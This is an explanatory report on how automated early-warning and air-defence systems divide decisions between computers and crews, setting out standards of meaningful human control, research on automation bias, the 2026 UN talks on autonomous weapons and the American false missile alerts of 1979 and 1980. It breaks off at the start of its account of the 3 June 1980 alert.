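# Human control in automated early-warning and air-defence systems: what the historical incidents show

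## How warning and air-defence systems divide the work between machines and people

An early-warning system uses satellites, radars and computers to detect a possible missile attack and report it to commanders, but it fires no weapons. An air-defence system uses radars and computers to detect and classify aircraft or missiles, and it shoots at them with missiles or guns. The United States and the Soviet Union built large networks of both kinds during the Cold War. Air defence has since spread widely. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of who controls such weapons, cites an estimate that 89 states operate air-defence systems.

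Since the late 1950s, crews have had minutes or seconds to accept or reject a computer's warning of attack. Some crews rejected false alerts. Others shot down airliners or allied aircraft. Whether these crews had practical control or only a formal role in the procedure depends on what they could see and what they could still change, which depend on how the equipment works.

### From sensor to action

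In both kinds of system a signal passes through six steps: sensor, track, classification, display, human assessment and action.

People have little to do when the sensor registers energy. Infrared satellites pick up the heat of a rocket's exhaust, while a radar transmits radio pulses and picks up the echoes. In a battery of Patriot, the US Army's mobile surface-to-air missile system, nobody sits at the radar. The Army field manual *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987) places the crew in a separate shelter on a truck, the only manned station in the battery during an air battle. From there the operators turn the transmitter on or off and point the radar in a chosen direction.

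A computer then joins successive echoes into a track, which is a record of one detected object's position, speed, height and label. The track is an inference, and interference or a stray reflection can produce one when no object is there, a fault that crews call ghosting. Operators see the track as a symbol moving on a screen, but they rarely have an independent view of the object.

Classification means labelling a detected object, which Patriot's computer can mark as friend, true friend, assumed friend, special friend, unknown or hostile. The evidence for a label includes the object's speed and trajectory, its position relative to known flight paths, and its reply, if any, to a coded radio question. The crew chooses the label in Patriot's manual identification mode, and the computer chooses it in automatic mode. Aegis, the US Navy's shipborne combat system, relied more on people in at least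 one respect. Bode and Watts report that US investigators found in 1988 that Aegis could not determine an aircraft's type, so people had to judge it.

The display determines how much of this the crew learns. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), an MIT course presentation rather than an official account, describes a round screen with friendly objects in green, unknown ones in amber and hostile ones in red. The colour shows an object's label but not the evidence for it. Operators can call up the object's flight history to check the label, but this takes time and they must first doubt the label. A camera can give them more evidence. The French firm Thales added an infrared camera to its short-range Crotale system, and one of its sales managers claimed that operators could now tell a dangerous aircraft from a toy drone, where radar had shown only that something was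 flying.

At the fifth step, people add information the computer lacks. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes this as applying "outside information and context". An officer may know that friendly jets are returning to base, or that the airport nearby handles civil traffic. The officer must also apply the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a unit may use force. In a Patriot battery, one officer identifies the object and decides whether to engage, and an assistant helps with the track and fires the missile. A battalion centre coordinates up to six batteries and communicates with higher headquarters, but the links can fail, and then the crew has little information beyond what is on its own screen.

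The two kinds of system differ at the action stage, where an early-warning crew sends or qualifies a report and an air-defence crew or computer launches a weapon. A Patriot operator can still abort the missile in flight, but only in the seconds before it reaches the target and only if something prompts the operator to reconsider.

### Identification friend or foe

In identification friend or foe (IFF), a transmitter at the radar sends a coded radio challenge, and a transponder aboard a friendly aircraft automatically answers with a code. Airliners also carry transponders, which answer with codes for air traffic control.

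A correct IFF reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly or civil. The lack of a valid reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly pilot's transponder may be broken, switched off or set to the wrong code. The crew or the computer therefore relies on other signs to conclude that an aircraft is an enemy. A reply can also mislead if an operator attributes it to another aircraft close by.

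According to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, found that identification friend or foe (IFF) "performed very poorly" for Patriot batteries in the 2003 Iraq war, and that the batteries had little or no contact with the radar aircraft tracking friendly planes. The lack of contact made the IFF failures more serious, because a crew that gets no IFF reply needs another way to check an aircraft's identity, by voice radio, through headquarters or from another sensor, and enough time to use it.

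### Early warning and the second sensor

An early-warning alert passes through more stages than an air-defence alert before anyone fires. Duty officers first judge whether the sensors and computers are working properly. Senior commanders then discuss the report, following a set conference procedure in the United States. Only a national leader or someone with delegated authority can order a nuclear launch, and missile crews must then receive, authenticate and carry out the order. At each stage, people can ask for more evidence, pass the warning on with their doubts noted, or decline to act.

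The main technical check is dual phenomenology, the rule that two kinds of sensor, such as infrared satellite and radar, should both show an attack before commanders believe it. The rule is meant to work because the two kinds go wrong for different reasons. Sunlight reflected from cloud can trigger an infrared detector, but radar would show no missile. The Moon can return a radar echo, but it has no exhaust plume for an infrared satellite to detect.

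However, the rule adds delay. A satellite can detect a launch soon after ignition, but a distant ground radar cannot detect the missile until it rises above the radar's horizon. An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive, and one launched from a submarine close to the coast can take much less, so waiting for radar takes up much of that time. The rule also guards only against faults in the sensors. If the error is in a computer that gathers both reports, a screen can show two sensors in agreement when neither has detected anything. Officers then have to contact the sensor sites directly.

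Even when many people are involved, they may have little time to think. Under launch on warning, a state may fire its missiles on the basis of sensor reports, before any warhead has exploded. All of these decisions must then fit into the flight time of the incoming missiles, minus the time the state needs to launch its own.

### Engagement modes

In air defence, the mode of operation determines what happens if the crew does nothing. In a fully manual engagement, a person finds the target, aims and fires, with help from the machine. American naval gunners in the Second World War worked this way. They kept the target in their sights by hand, and the Mark 14 gunsight corrected for how far the aircraft would move before the shells arrived.

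In semi-automatic mode, the computer detects and tracks objects and ranks them by priority, while the crew selects targets and engages them. Patriot does not fire in this mode without a person's approval. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts the engagement. Bode and Watts distinguish only between manual and automatic modes, and count any mode in which the operator authorises the launch as manual. They list Aegis among the systems that can also run automatically in certain circumstances, so knowing that a ship used Aegis is not enough to tell whether a person or the machine made a given decision.

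One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the control logic for Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American anti-missile system of the 1970s built to intercept a nuclear salvo at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly and civil aircraft, where mistakes of identity are more likely. In its first guidance, the Army told units not to use automatic mode. Hawley objects that the mode is mostly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator can direct it. He accepts automation against ballistic missiles, arguing that the work is too complex and too fast for people to perform each step.

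Two common terms describe these arrangements. A human is in the loop if the machine cannot fire or commit forces until a person approves, and on the loop if the machine proceeds unless a person stops it in time. Patriot's semi-automatic mode fits the first definition and its automatic mode the second. Usage varies, though. Bode and Watts distinguish five levels:

- People deliberate about a specific target before they start an attack.
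- People choose from a list of targets that a program suggests.
- A program selects the target and needs a person's approval.
- A program selects the target and gives a person a limited time to veto.
- A program selects and attacks without human involvement.

They classify someone who only approves the program's choice as on the loop, because that person reacts to a target the machine proposed and takes no active part in selecting it. They add that at machine speed approval can shrink to a short chance to object, which makes the third and fourth levels indistinguishable.

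Choosing the mode is an important human decision. But under the Army's manual, operators set the mode according to their unit's standing procedures, so the person who chose the default may not be the one at the console when a doubtful track appears.

### How common automation is

Bode and Watts examined 28 air-defence systems that at least sixty states have operated, and sorted them by the job that each does.

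| Type | Number | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Close-in weapons, the last defence of a ship or base | 11 | AK-630M, Crotale, Goalkeeper, Kashtan-M, MANTIS, Pantsir-S1, Phalanx, Rapier, SeaRAM, Sea Wolf, Type 730 |
| Area defence | 11 | BAMSE, Buk-M2, HQ-9, Iron Dome, KM-SAM, Patriot, S-400, Sea Ceptor, Sky Sabre, Spada 2000, Tor-M1 |
| Ballistic missile defence | 6 | Aegis (anti-missile version), Arrow, India's DRDO system, S-500, SAMP/T, THAAD |

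The survey was about automation, and the researchers left out some systems for lack of data, so the number 28 does not measure how many of the world's air-defence systems are automated. They also give no count for each function. The degree of automation differs between systems. The companion volume, *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2021), cites Thales's claim that Goalkeeper, a naval gun, performs the whole process from surveillance to destruction automatically, including the choice of the next target. For Crotale, it describes automatic detection and tracking, with an option for the operator to override the choice of sensor. India's system, according to people involved in its design, may need human intervention only to abort an interception.

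Several close-in weapons need about six seconds from detection to engagement in automatic mode, and the longer-range Russian S-400 reportedly needs nine or ten. Many such figures come from manufacturers, who may exaggerate automation to customers and play it down to critics. The figures also describe what the equipment can do, and crews may never use it that way.

### A time budget

A calculation with illustrative distances and speeds shows why designers want systems this fast. Suppose a radar detects an object 60 kilometres away, flying straight at a defended site at 300 metres per second, about the speed of a fast jet. The defenders want to hit it at least 15 kilometres from the site, a point it will reach in 150 seconds. Their missile averages 900 metres per second, so it needs about 17 seconds to cover those 15 kilometres. Bertuccelli's rough figures for Patriot allow 20 seconds for detection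 and another 20 to select a launcher and load data into the missile, which leaves about 93 seconds for human decisions.

In general, if D is the distance at detection, d the distance of the intercept, v the object's speed and u the missile's average speed:

time for people = (D − d)/v − d/u − detection time − launch preparation

| Illustrative case | Seconds to impact | Seconds left for people |
|---|---|---|
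| Detected at 60 km, 300 m/s, intercept at 15 km | 200 | 93 |
| Detected at 60 km, 600 m/s, intercept at 15 km | 100 | 18 |
| Detected at 20 km, 300 m/s, intercept at 5 km | 67 | 4 |

People get the time left over after the steps that take a fixed time, so their share shrinks faster than the total. Doubling the object's speed halves the time to impact but cuts the crew's time by four fifths. Bertuccelli puts verification and identification at 10 to 60 seconds. The first case leaves enough time for that and for a radio call or two. The second is tight, and in the third a person can only react. The crew faces the same deadline when the object is an airliner, because they do not yet know that it is not attacking.

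### Nominal and practical control

A person has nominal control if they hold the formal power to decide but lack the information, time, skill or freedom to use it. They have practical control if they could in fact have judged the case and changed the outcome. The system's mode setting does not determine which kind of control a crew has. An operator in the loop who has a red symbol and four seconds to decide may do no more than confirm the computer's label, while an operator on the loop with a minute and a working radio link may have a real chance to stop a mistake.

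Official assurances often leave this division of work unclear. Bode and Watts quote a 2014 British parliamentary answer in which Lord Astor of Hever, for the Ministry of Defence, said that even with Phalanx, an automated naval gun, "a human is required to authorise weapons release". If switching on automatic mode counts as authorisation, the person authorises release before any target has appeared. In Hawley's experience, officials considered the American requirement of "positive human control" met by little more than "a warm body" at the console. He adds that if the crew is not adequately trained, an automated system becomes fully automatic in practice, whatever the official procedure is.

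## What meaningful human control requires

A 2013 briefing on autonomous weapons by Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons law, called for "meaningful human control" over attacks. The phrase became the usual name for the standard that human involvement in the use of force must be more than nominal. Governments, lawyers and philosophers have since proposed several versions of that standard, and a crew that satisfies one version can fail another.

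### Control over each attack

Heather Roff, a political scientist, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 gave the phrase more content in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a briefing paper for diplomats in Geneva. They start from two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. And a person who presses a fire button whenever a computer gives the signal, without understanding the situation, does not control the weapon in any substantive sense. They then list what control needs:

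- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
- The user has accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the context.
- A person can judge and act in time, and can intervene in time.
- Someone is accountable for the result.

Much of this work happens before or after the shot, in design, training and investigation. But Roff and Moyes apply the standard to each individual attack, because the laws of war require commanders to judge each time whether the target is military, whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, and what precautions are possible. The longer a weapon operates unsupervised and the larger the area it covers, the less its commander knows about the circumstances in which it will strike. An order to run a missile battery automatically all day would in effect approve an attack on every aircraft that the computer later labelled hostile.

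### Reasons and responsibility

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, put less weight on how close a person is to the trigger. Their *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) adapts a theory of moral responsibility in which people control an action if the process that produces it is their own and responds to reasons. They set two conditions for meaningful human control.

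The first condition, called tracking, requires the whole system, people and machines together, to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. For example, a battery should hold its fire if the approaching aircraft is an airliner. If the software cannot tell an airliner from a bomber and no person identifies the aircraft, the battery fails this condition, even if an officer pressed the button.

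The second requirement is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be able to understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects.

On this account, people can control a weapon even when nobody is at the console. An engineer who programs the software to hold fire on objects that follow civil air routes applies a human reason to thousands of later engagements. But testers can hardly verify that a system will respond to the right reasons in a case nobody foresaw, and the one person who understands the system may have left the project years before the weapon fires. The account also gives the officer at the console little guidance on what to do.

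### Judgment, limits on use and established practice

American policy uses the word "judgment" rather than "control". Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designers to build weapons that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In *Human-Machine Interaction*, a 2018 working paper for the Geneva talks, the United States argued that no single level suits every weapon and situation, and that judgment does not require manual control. A captain exercises judgment in deciding to switch on the ship's defences, and the software may then carry out the captain's intention more accurately than a tired gunner would.

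The word "appropriate" does not set a minimum level. The directive also exempts some weapons from its special review by senior officials, including supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden attack by missiles and other objects. Many air-defence weapons fall into that group.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, focuses on whether users can foresee and limit a weapon's effects. Since 2021 it has sought a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the targets, duration, area and scale of use, along with human supervision and the ability to intervene in time. In a working paper for the August 2026 session in Geneva, the ICRC (2026) recommended restricting these weapons to "military objectives by nature", meaning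 objects that are military in themselves, such as missiles or warships. This excludes objects such as bridges, which become targets only because of how an army uses them. The restriction would let a ship's gun fire automatically at an incoming missile, but it would not prevent misidentification, since an airliner that a computer mislabels as an attacking jet would appear to be a permitted target.

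Ingvild Bode, a political scientist at the University of Southern Denmark, argues that practice sets the standard for human control, whatever states declare. She and Tom Watts contend in their study of air-defence systems that decades of design choices, training and routine use have made a minimal human role seem normal, without any public decision that it was enough. They disapprove of this, and say that to exercise real control in a specific use of force, operators must understand how the system makes decisions and where it is weak, understand the situation around them, and be able to question the system's choice of target.

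This argument explains how a government can promise human control and still field a weapon that leaves the operator little to do. It is harder to show that the practice has created a norm, meaning a shared view of what is right. Governments that said nothing about automated air defence may have accepted it or never considered it.

### Where the standards part

| Standard | When people exercise control | What they need |
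|---|---|---|
| Roff and Moyes | Before, during and after use, with a judgement for each attack | Accurate information, time, a chance to intervene |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | At any stage, including design | A system that responds to human reasons, and a responsible person able to understand it |
| US directive | At whatever stage suits the weapon | A level of judgment appropriate to the context |
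| ICRC | Before use through limits, during use through supervision | Foreseeable effects, a chance to intervene |
| Bode and Watts | In each specific use of force | Understanding of the system and the situation, ability to question the machine |

Accounts of meaningful human control differ on when a person must exercise it. For example, the captain of a warship in open ocean, far from any air route, might switch on an automatic gun for an hour because missiles are on their way. Nobody approves the individual shots, so this fails a strict requirement for control at the moment of firing. It can pass on the American and Delft accounts, because the captain's judgment and the limits on place, time and target already provide human control. If the same ship were in a strait crowded with airliners, the captain's earlier decision would no longer settle whether a particular object is a threat.

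The Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), a body of diplomats and specialists that meets in Geneva, has discussed the same issue. According to the disarmament newsletter *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, published by Reaching Critical Will, the group's chair asked delegates whether people could sometimes exercise control indirectly, for instance before the system selects and engages a target.

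The other disagreement is whether a person's approval is enough or they must also understand what they approve. Officials giving assurances tend to count approvals, which are easy to record because the operator either pressed the button or didn't. Roff and Moyes, Bode and Watts, and the Delft philosophers all require understanding, which investigators have to infer from training, displays and testimony. The choice matters less if people reliably notice when a machine is wrong, and psychologists have tested whether they do.

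### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers distinguish errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not report it, from errors of commission, in which they follow a wrong instruction from the machine.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick used a simple flight simulation with 80 students to test how people respond when a computer aid misses an event or recommends a wrong action. All the students had gauges that were always correct, and half also had an aid that announced most of the events needing a response. On events the aid failed to announce, students who had it responded correctly about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students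 followed it in about 65 per cent of cases, although the gauges contradicted it.

Professionals made similar errors. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put 25 airline pilots through simulated flights in which a message falsely reported an engine fire, with no other sign of one. All the pilots who received the message shut down the engine. Afterwards, about two thirds of them remembered seeing at least one other sign of fire. An investigator who relied on these pilots' memories would have concluded that they had checked the warning.

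Skitka and colleagues later found, in *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss events the automation did not announce and to follow its wrong instructions. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions but no less likely to miss events. In their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found the bias in both novices and experts and concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it. Both findings can hold if training reduces these errors without eliminating them.

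The effect is smaller in some other settings. Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt reviewed 74 studies in *Automation Bias* (2012). Where they could pool results from medical decision aids, wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent. The same researchers then gave 26 British family doctors 20 invented prescribing cases, first without advice and then with it. The advice changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 5.2 per cent of cases but corrected a wrong answer in 13.1 per cent, so on average the doctors did better with a fallible aid than without one.

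In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn report the experiment closest to air defence. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, showed some of them advice from a human or an AI aid, and let them change their answers. People who knew the least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust the machine. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. A short course on a new system might therefore make an operator more likely to rely on it too much, though the experiment compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone.

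A gunner who wrongly ignores a real attack may die, and so has a stronger reason to defer to the machine than the participants in these experiments, who were in no danger. But crews also spend far longer with their equipment than students do and may learn its faults, although Hawley describes Patriot crews who trusted theirs too readily. The percentages therefore do not apply to combat. The experiments do show that people often fail to use contrary evidence on the screen in front of them, so an operator's approval is weak proof that anyone checked the machine's conclusion.

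### Five conditions for testing a case

The standards and experiments together yield five conditions for judging whether someone had practical control in a particular incident. The grouping is this report's own and does not appear in this form in any of the sources.

- **Independent information.** The person has evidence that does more than repeat the machine's conclusion. Roff and Moyes require accurate information about the context, and the automation-bias experiments show why a second display of the same inference is not enough. A radio call to the aircraft would count, while a red symbol and an alarm that both come from one radar track would not.
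- **Time.** The person can consult that evidence and reach a judgement before the outcome is fixed. This comes from Roff and Moyes's demand for timely human judgement and action.
- **Skill.** The person knows how the system works and how it fails, as Bode and Watts require of the operator. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask for such understanding in at least one person, who may be elsewhere.
- **Authority to refuse.** The person may disregard the machine without breaking orders. The clearest source is a civilian one, Article 14 of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024), under which the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to override its output or decide not to use it. The Act exempts military systems.
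- **Means to stop or reverse the action.** The person can halt the process after it has begun, for example by aborting a missile or withdrawing a warning. Roff and Moyes ask for a potential for timely intervention, and the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the expert group in Geneva, contains a provision for deactivating weapons "in a timely manner".

The conditions for meaningful human control depend on one another. An extra minute is of little use to a crew that has nobody to call, and a well-trained officer who has recognised a false track still needs permission to act on it. The conditions also apply to people other than the operator. A commander who had four days to choose the engagement mode may have met conditions that an officer with four seconds at the console could not.

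The outcome alone does not show whether a crew had meaningful control either. A crew can misjudge an aircraft despite meeting all five conditions, or hold its fire by luck without meeting any of them.

An invented case shows how an operator can approve a shot without meaningful control over it. A lieutenant runs a short-range missile battery in semi-automatic mode. The computer labels an object 20 kilometres away as hostile, with 95 per cent confidence. The confidence figure comes from the same radar track as the label, and the telephone line to air traffic control is dead. The object is closing at the speed of a fast jet, which leaves her about four seconds to decide. Her standing orders require her to engage anything labelled hostile inside the zone unless headquarters forbids it. She approves the shot, as she has every other shot that day.

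The operator knows that the radar tends to produce false tracks, and she can destroy the missile during its five- or six-second flight, so she has the skill and the means to stop an attack. But she lacks independent information, time and the authority to refuse. The log still records a human decision for every launch. A working telephone and better orders would help, but she would not have time to make a call. If anyone can have practical control here, it is the people who decide where the battery stands, which aircraft may fly nearby and when the crew may fire.

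### The UN talks after the 2026 review conference

States have discussed these standards mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties act by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

By December 2025 the expert group, the GGE on LAWS, had drafted a fairly demanding account of control. It provisionally agreed that the lawful use of autonomous weapons needs "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The draft's measures included limits on targets, duration, area and the number of engagements; a human assessment of legal obligations; training; understandable interfaces; and steps to reduce automation bias. Most of the five conditions have some counterpart in the draft, but it did not expressly give an operator the authority to refuse, and it did not require information from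 a source other than the weapon.

The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, after late cuts. According to Fakti's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, a Bulgarian summary of a Washington Post investigation, American and Russian diplomats removed the requirement that weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner, a clause on ethical considerations, and a provision for a person to check certain targets that AI had identified. The Post relied on documents and on three people familiar with the negotiations. Austria's delegate also complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) still called the text a sufficient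 foundation for negotiating a treaty.

A requirement for control and human judgement remained, but governments interpreted it differently. According to another automatic United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate understood that it created no new legal standard and did not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. Russia held that each state should choose its own forms and methods of control. Austria insisted that humans must always remain in control.

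The chair recorded that the report's description of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system can do, and that the group had declined to define these weapons by their purpose or primary function. A Patriot battery seems to fit this description because it has an automatic mode, even if its crew seldom uses it. Early-warning systems do not fit it because they carry no weapon.

At the review conference that ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, states agreed to "elaborate" an instrument over two years, but did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) reports that government experts will develop the text and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) writes that a majority had backed negotiations on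 a binding protocol earlier in the week, but that by half past three on the last morning, after Russian objections, "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed from the text. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and his account of the closed sessions is partly second-hand. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* also describes a softened agreement without binding rules, and reports that activists blamed Russia and the United States.

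Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Pressure for a treaty also comes from the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Assembly adopted its third annual resolution on the subject, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), on 1 December 2025, and 163 states in one of its committees supported a call for negotiations in October 2026. No treaty specific to autonomous weapons yet specifies how much control an air-defence crew must have.

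### What nuclear states have promised

Nuclear states have made political promises outside the CCW talks. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised in *Principles and Responsible Practices for Nuclear Weapon States* to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The American *Nuclear Posture Review* of the same year contained a similar commitment to keep a human in the loop. In December 2024 Congress made it US policy that artificial intelligence should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision.

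China joined the United States in a narrower statement on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, meeting in Lima, affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia joined neither the three-power commitment nor the Lima statement.

The difference in wording matters for early warning. "Informing" a decision plausibly includes judging whether a satellite has detected a missile or a reflection, so the three Western states have promised a human role in assessing warnings as well as in deciding whether to use the weapons. The Lima statement covers only the decision to use them. A state could honour it while a computer alone assessed the alarm and passed the result to a leader with a few minutes to choose.

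None of these commitments defines control or provides for inspections, and none guarantees that the person in control will have time or independent information. Pavel Podvig, an analyst of Russian nuclear forces, doubts that a human in the loop is much of a safeguard. The Western commitment at least covers the officers who receive the first report and decide whether to believe it.

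## The view that human judgement was the working safeguard: the American false alerts of 1979 and 1980

Between October 1979 and June 1980, American radars and computers falsely warned several times that Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Officers rejected every warning, usually within minutes. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the last of these alerts for the Senate Armed Services Committee. They concluded in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) that the electronics had failed, but that people had recognised the error and prevented any irrevocable step. They denied that the country had come close to nuclear war.

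Defence secretary Harold Brown was just as firm. In *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980), he told President Jimmy Carter that there was "no chance" of anyone taking irretrievable action on ambiguous computer information. He wrote that his department knew an automated warning system would sometimes mislead and had therefore built human safeguards into it. The New Zealand newspaper The Press (1980) reported the opposite view from the Soviet news agency TASS, which claimed that the world had spent several minutes on the brink of nuclear war.

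The official case rests on how warnings were handled as well as on the fact that no war began. American officers sorted doubtful signals every day, they could check one source of data against another, and a launch would have needed further decisions by more senior people.

### Three levels of conference

Four command posts received missile warnings. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, collected data from every sensor. Strategic Air Command (SAC), in Nebraska, controlled the nuclear bombers. The National Military Command Center in the Pentagon and its alternate in Maryland served the national leadership.

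Infrared satellites and the Pave Paws radars, which watched for submarine-launched missiles, sent their data straight to all four posts. Other radars, including those that watched for Soviet intercontinental missiles, reported only to NORAD, which analysed the data and passed on the results. An officer at SAC or the Pentagon could therefore compare what the satellites and Pave Paws had detected with what NORAD's computers had sent.

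When the data looked threatening or unclear, the posts held a conference call. There were three levels.

| Conference | Who takes part | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the command posts | 1,544 routine and 78 for possible threats in 1979; 2,159 and 69 in the first half of 1980 |
| Threat assessment | More senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Four in 1979 and 1980 |
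| Missile attack | All senior personnel, including the president | Never, as of October 1980 |

*Defensive Watch* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1985) reports that, at the lowest level, NORAD's command director contacted sensor sites around the world and told the other posts whether a launch threatened North America. A threat assessment conference also triggered steps to protect the forces, such as preparing airborne command posts for take-off.

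By these counts, duty officers considered a possible threat about every five days in 1979 and nearly twice as often in the first half of 1980. This gave them frequent practice at doubting warnings, but it could also make people less alert. Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, complained of "complacency" about false alerts, and Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead someone to ignore a real one.

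The practice also did not cover faults in computers and communications equipment, because every routine conference began with something that a sensor had picked up or with a change to the sensors themselves. Such faults were rarer. NORAD's spokesmen guessed that these faults produced a false message two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records before June 1980.

Two of the four threat assessment conferences concerned real objects. On 3 October 1979 a radar on the West Coast mistook a spent rocket body, about to fall out of orbit, for a missile from a submarine. William Odom, military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, was on the call and wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) that the radar had indicated "with high confidence" an impact 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Under the procedure, the Pentagon's duty officer should have brought in the national security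 adviser, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and Brown. The officers considered this, but the alert never reached the level of a missile attack conference.

The episode supports the official view because the officers used discretion that their written procedure did not give them. They had very little time to use it. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, Odom wondered what to do with the four or five minutes before the missile would strike.

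In the other case, on the night of 14 March 1980, Washington time, the Soviet Union did fire missiles, from the area of the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. The computed range of impact points for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that officers ended the threat assessment conference after five minutes, once they had established that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka. He thought they had been prudent to convene it. SAC had changed the readiness of its forces two minutes before the conference began.

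### Simulated missiles on live screens: 9 November 1979

In 1979 NORAD was testing new software on the computers that also handled real warnings. It had asked for a separate test computer, but the request failed for lack of funds. On 9 November a simulated Soviet attack passed from the test into the live warning display, and the system automatically sent it to the other command posts.

NORAD's staff could not tell at once that the attack was not real, and began the procedures for responding to a mass raid. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, records that NORAD sent up ten fighters. The aircraft from which the president would command the forces in a nuclear war also took off, without the president on board. The alarm got as far as Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, who was called during the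 night.

Brown explained the episode to Carter in a memo that Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded to Brzezinski. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed signs that did not fit a real attack. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars had detected no missiles and the satellites had registered no launches, though both were working. A threat assessment conference judged the attack false in less than six minutes. Brown found this reassuring, and praised a design that "places human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes".

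This alert supports the official view more strongly than any of the others. Someone had prepared the data to resemble a mass attack, and the same false attack appeared at several posts, including NORAD. Officers who only compared NORAD's display with SAC's copy would have found that the two matched. The officers had to check what the sensors had detected, and they did so quickly. Brown partly credited the direct lines from the sensors, without which the officers would have had nothing to check the computer's data against.

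The accounts differ on how long the alert lasted and how far it went. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes as the time NORAD took to declare that it was confident no attack was under way, while Brown gives six. The two figures may measure different intervals, but two minutes is a large part of the warning time for a missile fired from a nearby submarine.

Brown also told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that bomber crews went to their planes and missile crews went on heightened alert. Brown was writing within two weeks of the alert and had access to his department's records, though he had a reason to reassure the president. Wright adds that relations with Moscow were fairly calm that month, which made it easier to doubt the warning.

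Nobody established exactly what had gone wrong. In a popular version, which Wright repeats, a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. Hartinger (1980), the general in command of NORAD, reported after four months of tests that investigators could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. The officers on duty had rejected the warning without needing to know the cause.

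Test data went out as real twice more, on 5 and 6 March 1980. The second time, an operator in Australia followed a mistaken instruction and set a switch to the wrong position. Officers spotted both errors immediately and no forces reacted, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). A NORAD general was supervising both tests, and the organisers had given every participant 72 hours' notice of the second. People who know that a simulation is running can recognise a false attack much more easily.

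### Thirty-three minutes on 3 June 1980

On 28 May 1980, SAC's display showed 2,020 approaching missiles for six seconds. At almost the same time, the display at the Pentagon's alternate post in Maryland showed 9,000. The numbers vanished before anyone acted, and NORAD began a technical investigation.

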